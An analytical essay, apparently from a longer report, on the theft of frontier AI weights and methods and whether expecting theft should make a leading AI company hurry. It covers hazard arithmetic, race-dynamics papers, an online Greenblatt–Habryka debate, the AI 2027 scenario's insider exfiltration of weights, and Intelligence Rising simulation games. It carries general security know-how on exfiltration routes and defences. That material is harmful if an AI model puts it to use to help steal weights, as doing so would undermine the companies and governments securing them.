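To protect its methods, a company has to guard its weights, which reveal some of them, and everything its researchers write and say. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal methods and consulted 20 experts, who rated spying through people and other non-technical routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A weight enclave doesn't stop an employee from giving away an important idea at a party or in a conference talk.

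The main defence is to tell each person only what their job requires, so that few people know the whole of a method. That would be a large change for a company where, by Dean's estimate, up to 2,000 people have privileged access to the most useful secrets. At the two highest levels of protection, the company may also need shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than guarding weights does, because researchers can work without access to the weights more easily than without talking to each other.

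A company can't solve this by guarding a few selected ideas. Some of the most valuable ideas, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, are also the easiest to pass on. A secret can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, until newer methods replace it or someone else discovers it. If AI speeds up everyone's research, many secrets will lose their value sooner, but a thief who also has the leader's research model will need less time to use them.

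## Whether the expectation of theft should make a leader hurry

The security professionals Dean polled largely agreed that some state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. A leader that believes this has a reason to use its model quickly, while nobody else has it, but also a reason to slow down and protect the model.

A leader can hurry in several ways, and an argument for one may not support the others. It can sell the model to more people, which adds machines and staff that a thief could exploit. It can use the model more heavily inside the company, which involves fewer outsiders. Or it can rush to build the next model, which gives thieves a better target.

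### The case for using the model now

A company can use a temporary lead to gain things that a thief can't copy. Sales bring in money for chips, and customers who have organised their work around a model won't leave just because a foreign intelligence service has it too. The simple model left out these lasting gains because it assumed that a theft ends all the benefit. Suppose a company triples its deployment, which multiplies its monthly benefit by 1.73 and raises the monthly hazard of theft from 0.10 to 0.18. Over two years, its expected total benefit rises by only 4 per cent if a theft ends the benefit, but by 54 per cent if half the benefit continues after a theft.

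Sales can also pay for security. If Ladish is right that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget, a company without much revenue could hardly afford it. But money does little to speed up the slowest steps, such as waiting for better chips, and the company has to choose to spend it on security. Dean expected American companies to see little reason to do so in 2025, because they gained more from letting many employees work with the weights.

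If a rival will have the model within a year, other organisations should use it before then to find and repair the flaws in their software. The organisations in Project Glasswing soon found more flaws than they could fix. Their experience is a good argument for giving defenders a model early, but a weaker one for selling it to everyone, because attackers would then get it on the same day.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a military version of the case for hurrying. Weights are easy to copy in secret, and the first country to deploy weapons run by artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as human experts in every field) might gain an irreversible advantage. Together, these create what the paper calls a "digital first-strike" incentive, which existing treaties can't address. Two countries that reason this way could each attack out of fear of the other.

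### What each side has to assume

The main argument against hurrying is that it brings the theft forward. In the simple model, this makes haste self-defeating once deployment's share of the hazard exceeds β, the percentage by which the benefit grows when deployment grows by 1 per cent.

The case for hurrying is strongest if the theft will come soon whatever the company does. For example, if the most likely thief is an employee who already has access, turning customers away hardly delays the theft. The benefits of hurrying also have to arrive quickly or outlast the theft. A company that needs two years to turn its model into lasting income gains little from a head start of ten months.

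Waiting is justified only if the company uses the time to improve its security. If it holds the model back for six months without doing so, the risk of theft is lower during those months but then returns to its old level. The company also has to finish the improvements before a thief succeeds, and its lead has to last until they are finished.

A leader that expects an early theft has less reason to build an AI model but, once it has built one, more reason to use it quickly. With the simple model's figures and β at 0.5, doubling the part of the hazard that doesn't depend on deployment doubles the best scale of deployment, from 1.5 to 3, but cuts the expected total from 10.2 to 7.2.

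### Whether easy theft slows the race

Some people argue that better security could make the race between AI developers worse. *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a short post by Jordan on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain a commercial or military advantage by paying to train one, so only philanthropists would fund AGI. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be enormous. The post argues that each improvement in security moves the world towards the second extreme, making winning more valuable and losing more frightening.

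Jordan objected that this reasoning implies investors shouldn't pay for AGI while states can steal it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One explanation is that investors want paying customers and don't need to be the only ones with the model. If Banerjee is right that a state would struggle to win those customers with a stolen model, the risk of theft by states does little to discourage companies from racing. It should discourage governments more, since they want an advantage over the states most likely to steal the model.

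*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies this argument to governments. It rejects the view that a country should rush to build AGI to win a "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough superiority to take control of everyone else. The winner might need to be many steps ahead, and it will never have that lead over a rival that can steal its model. The paper adds that AI companies are very unlikely to be able to stop such thefts with a few months of quick fixes.

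Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the race with a game between two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, rather than the 2 that supporters of racing would give, because a race makes accidents and war more likely. Each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Theft can change that by reducing the 4 points for racing alone. Suppose the slower country steals the model with probability q, and both countries then get 1 point, as if both had raced. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3q on average, which is less than the 3 points for both holding back if q exceeds one-third. In that case, a country that trusts its rival not to race should hold back too, but one that expects its rival to race should still race, because it gets 1 point by racing and an average of only q by holding back.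 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the points matters, so the one-third isn't an estimate. The example also assumes that a thief catches up completely, which a shortage of chips or skilled engineers could prevent.

### Greenblatt and Habryka

Ryan Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka disagreed online about whether protecting weights makes a race safer. Greenblatt thinks the important question is when companies will get extremely strong security. In his example, a company with weak security trains a model that makes AI research about ten times as fast. It does so to make money, despite the risk of theft. China steals the model immediately, and the US government then secures the company. Nobody steals the later models, but China's research is now much faster too, so the US rushes to build AI far smarter than humans to stay ahead.

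If the security had been ready earlier, the US might have had a longer lead and a better position in negotiations, and so could have gone more slowly. Greenblatt doubted that a company with poor security would have to pause to improve it, and thought such a pause might come too early to be useful. He would rather pause once AI is powerful enough to transform society.

Another participant gave numbers for a similar case, in which a leader needs 8 months at full speed to build two further generations of AI, the second of them superintelligent. A rival with a fifth of the computing power gets the leader's current model. The rival would probably be much slower, but the leader can't rule out that the rival needs only 5 months, so the leader doesn't dare slow down. Without the leader's weights, the rival would first need at least 12 months to build a similar model. The leader would then have 17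 months for 8 months of work and could spend more than half its computing power on safety.

The 5 months seem to cover only one of the two generations the rival has to build. Counting both would give the leader 10 months after a theft and 22 without one. The leader could then slow down slightly even after a theft, but would still have much more time without one.

Habryka wasn't sure whether better protection of model weights would make the race better or worse. He thought the race could get worse if each side feared that the other had a decisive model and couldn't check. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. Each invests more to be safe, then invests more again when it sees the other doing the same. If they could steal each other's models, they would know that neither was well ahead. Habryka also thought a country would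 be less tempted to rush if its opponents could catch up almost at once, though he considered this a smaller benefit of theft than the ability to check.

Habryka doubted that companies would ever have the security Greenblatt described. Thousands of people need access to a deployed model, and it has to be connected to the internet. He thought attackers had a large advantage against such a system, and that keeping states from stealing the weights would be unprecedented.

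Greenblatt thought countries could find other ways to check on each other, and that spies might already tell them enough. Habryka replied that a country allowed to query its rival's model couldn't easily tell whether it was the rival's best. He compared the situation to nuclear arms control, where each side benefits from knowing how many weapons the other has. Another participant objected that counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any warheads, whereas a country that steals a model can use it to build a better one. Habryka agreed that this was an important argument against letting models spread.

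Greenblatt's argument doesn't require perfect security. Even delaying a theft would help, because in his example the damage comes from a theft that happens before the company is ready. Habryka's second argument is harder to reconcile with how companies behave, because the leading ones invest heavily in new models even though they admit they can't keep states out. His point about checking is stronger, but theft is a poor way to reassure anyone, because the victim learns nothing about the thief's own models and the thief can't be sure he took the best one.

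More openness doesn't always help either. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a theoretical paper about two companies whose development work could cause a disaster that ruins both. The companies race until the disaster happens if they trust each other very little, and almost certainly stop if they trust each other a lot. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible, and more openness can at first make stopping less likely, because each company would rather wait and stop second if it can quickly see whether the other has stopped. Openness helps again only when they can detect a stop fast enough.

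### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of how a theft might affect a race. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over AI research.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain and the US government | China |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | OpenBrain reaches SL3 | DeepCent is about six months behind, and intelligence agencies plan a theft |
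| January 2027 | OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for its own research and doesn't release it | Spies inside OpenBrain know what Agent-2 can do |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government, which adds security requirements | China steals Agent-2 |
| March to May 2027 | OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and closes many fast connections out of its data centres | DeepCent gets Agent-2 running and uses it for research |
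| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases the cheaper Agent-3-mini and keeps Agent-3 | DeepCent works with improved versions of Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress in methods 25-fold | DeepCent is two months behind, with a tenfold speed-up |

In AI 2027, China has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. It may get only one chance, but OpenBrain may tighten its security in the meantime. An AI leader that tightens its security slowly and visibly could therefore prompt a rival to steal sooner, though the rival would get an older model.

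OpenBrain never sells Agent-2, so selling it too quickly can't have caused the theft, though OpenBrain does hurry its internal research. The thieves use an insider's access to copy the weights out in pieces in under two hours. In the simple model, this theft comes from *a*, the part of the hazard that remains even without customers.

Closing the fast connections to protect Agent-3 is fairly quick and hardly slows OpenBrain's work. Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes, and with those connections closed, a similar theft would take more than three months. The US government still can't rule out a top-priority Chinese operation, but it expects to notice preparations for one. If the fix is really that quick and slows work so little, OpenBrain should have made it before February.

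The theft cuts OpenBrain's lead from six months to two, but by then OpenBrain makes far more progress each month. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's progress in methods 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lead equals about nine months of unaided work. By June 2027, the speed-up is tenfold and still rising, so a two-month lead in August equals at least 20 months of unaided work.

The theft also makes both governments more aggressive. The US launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The White House later considers a treaty but prefers to extend America's lead, and China's approaches to American diplomats lead to no agreement. The story resembles Greenblatt's example more than Habryka's hope that shared access would calm the race.

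*AI 2027* is a scenario whose writers chose what happened, so none of this is evidence that events would go that way. One of them later said that whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 had been a toss-up. They decided against it because another theft would be much harder and China, only two or three months behind, would gain less from it. Greenblatt thought China would probably have stolen the weights again, partly because models might be smaller and easier to compress than the scenario assumed.

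### What happened in simulation games

In simulation games, players make decisions without knowing how the game will end. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising. They ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total.

Four teams usually play as two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a trade restriction or a spying operation, and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep these choices secret. The teams commit to their actions at the same time, and a facilitator determines the outcome, often with dice.

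Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. The victims often found out late, and realized that their successful work might have been for nothing because they hadn't secured it. Surprisingly often, one alliance led in AI research and the other in hacking. The second alliance could then catch up by stealing in the last turn, which sometimes led to negotiations and sometimes to an attack. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing the most advanced AI.

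Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

These results are better evidence of how people reason under pressure than of how likely theft is. The designers gave teams "cyber power" to use against one another, so thefts were almost bound to happen. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They didn't publish a count of thefts or compare teams that hurried with teams that secured their work first, so we can't tell from the games whether haste led to earlier thefts.

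Most groups included people who worked in AI or were training to, but probably few players had experience running a government. Players also knew the game would end that day, which probably made them more reckless near the end. Even so, it is worrying that people who knew a lot about AI risk so often left security until too late.

### Why a company may choose differently from a country

A company that hardens its security bears the full expense and the delay to its research, but much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. For example, the company doesn't lose customers if a foreign army uses the stolen model to find targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make companies careful.

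In the example where half the benefit outlasts a theft, a company that triples its deployment gains about nine months' worth of its old benefit. But the rival has the weights for an extra 3.6 of the 24 months. If the harm to the rest of the country in each of those months is more than 2.5 times the company's old monthly benefit, the country as a whole loses, though the company's accounts don't include that harm. Wider use of the model also benefits the country, which would raise the 2.5 threshold.

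Competition widens the difference. Suppose two American companies have equally good models, each with a theft hazard of 0.10 a month. China then has a 91 per cent chance of stealing at least one of them within a year. If one company cuts its hazard to 0.02, the chance falls only to 76 per cent, because China can still steal from the other. If both companies do so, it falls to 38 per cent. A company that acted alone would pay the whole cost of its hardening and might lose customers to its competitor during the work, but would do little for the country's lead.

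A government could change this by requiring the same security from every leading company or by paying for some of it. It can also offer help that companies can't buy. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a company without a proper vetting system can't get classified intelligence about threats or divide up its sensitive work. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* concludes that solving the incentive problem probably requires government involvement, though this has its own risks. In *AI 2027*, for example, some OpenBrain employees lose their jobs for their political views or for their concern about AI safety.

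Governments may also act too late. Dean expected the US government to step in only after China had stolen a frontier model, and partly in response to the theft. In the Intelligence Rising games, governments mostly reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one.

A country doesn't always have more reason to be patient than a company. If it fears that a rival will soon have the same model, it may want its armed forces to use the model immediately. It may also want to extend its lead to buy time. Clark reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants America to do this so that it can manage the risks of automated AI research. That only works if rivals can't steal the extra lead and the country uses the time for safety instead of racing further ahead.

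### Selling older models and guarding the newest

A company can sell an older model widely and keep its newest in a few well-protected places. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* criticises AI companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups", but it dismisses the theft of GPT-4's weights as unimportant. It argues that the important thing is to protect the far more powerful models that come later.

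This course limits what a thief can gain from the easiest models to steal. If he is 8 months behind the leader and needs a month to set up a stolen copy, stealing a 6-month-old public model gains him 1 month, while stealing a brand-new model would gain him 7.

The public model has to have different weights from the newest model, though, unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. Releasing a smaller model trained on the newest one's answers would keep the best weights out of public data centres. OpenBrain's release of Agent-3-mini is a similar example from fiction.

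A company's best model can be stolen even if it is kept inside the company, as the theft of Agent-2 illustrates. In the simple model, serving no customers lowers the monthly hazard of theft from 0.10 to 0.06, which still leaves a 51 per cent chance of theft within a year. To lower that chance much further, the company has to make the model harder to steal from the inside.

Selling an older model also doesn't protect the company's methods, and RAND warns that a leak of those methods could save rivals years of work. A company that speeds up its internal research produces more secrets worth stealing, even if it never sells the resulting model.

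How much a company loses by holding back its best model depends mostly on competitors. It loses little while nobody else sells anything as good, but customers leave once a competitor does. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini only when other American companies are getting close. By then a leader gives up less by releasing a model, because the advantage it was protecting through secrecy is already shrinking.

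A leader can also use the delay to help others prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are safe and open ones turn out to be dangerous, the leaders' head start would give them about six months to warn people and plan a response. A company could use that time to harden its security while software makers use the new model to fix their products. The company would still be hurrying, but it would add a limited number of users instead of millions.
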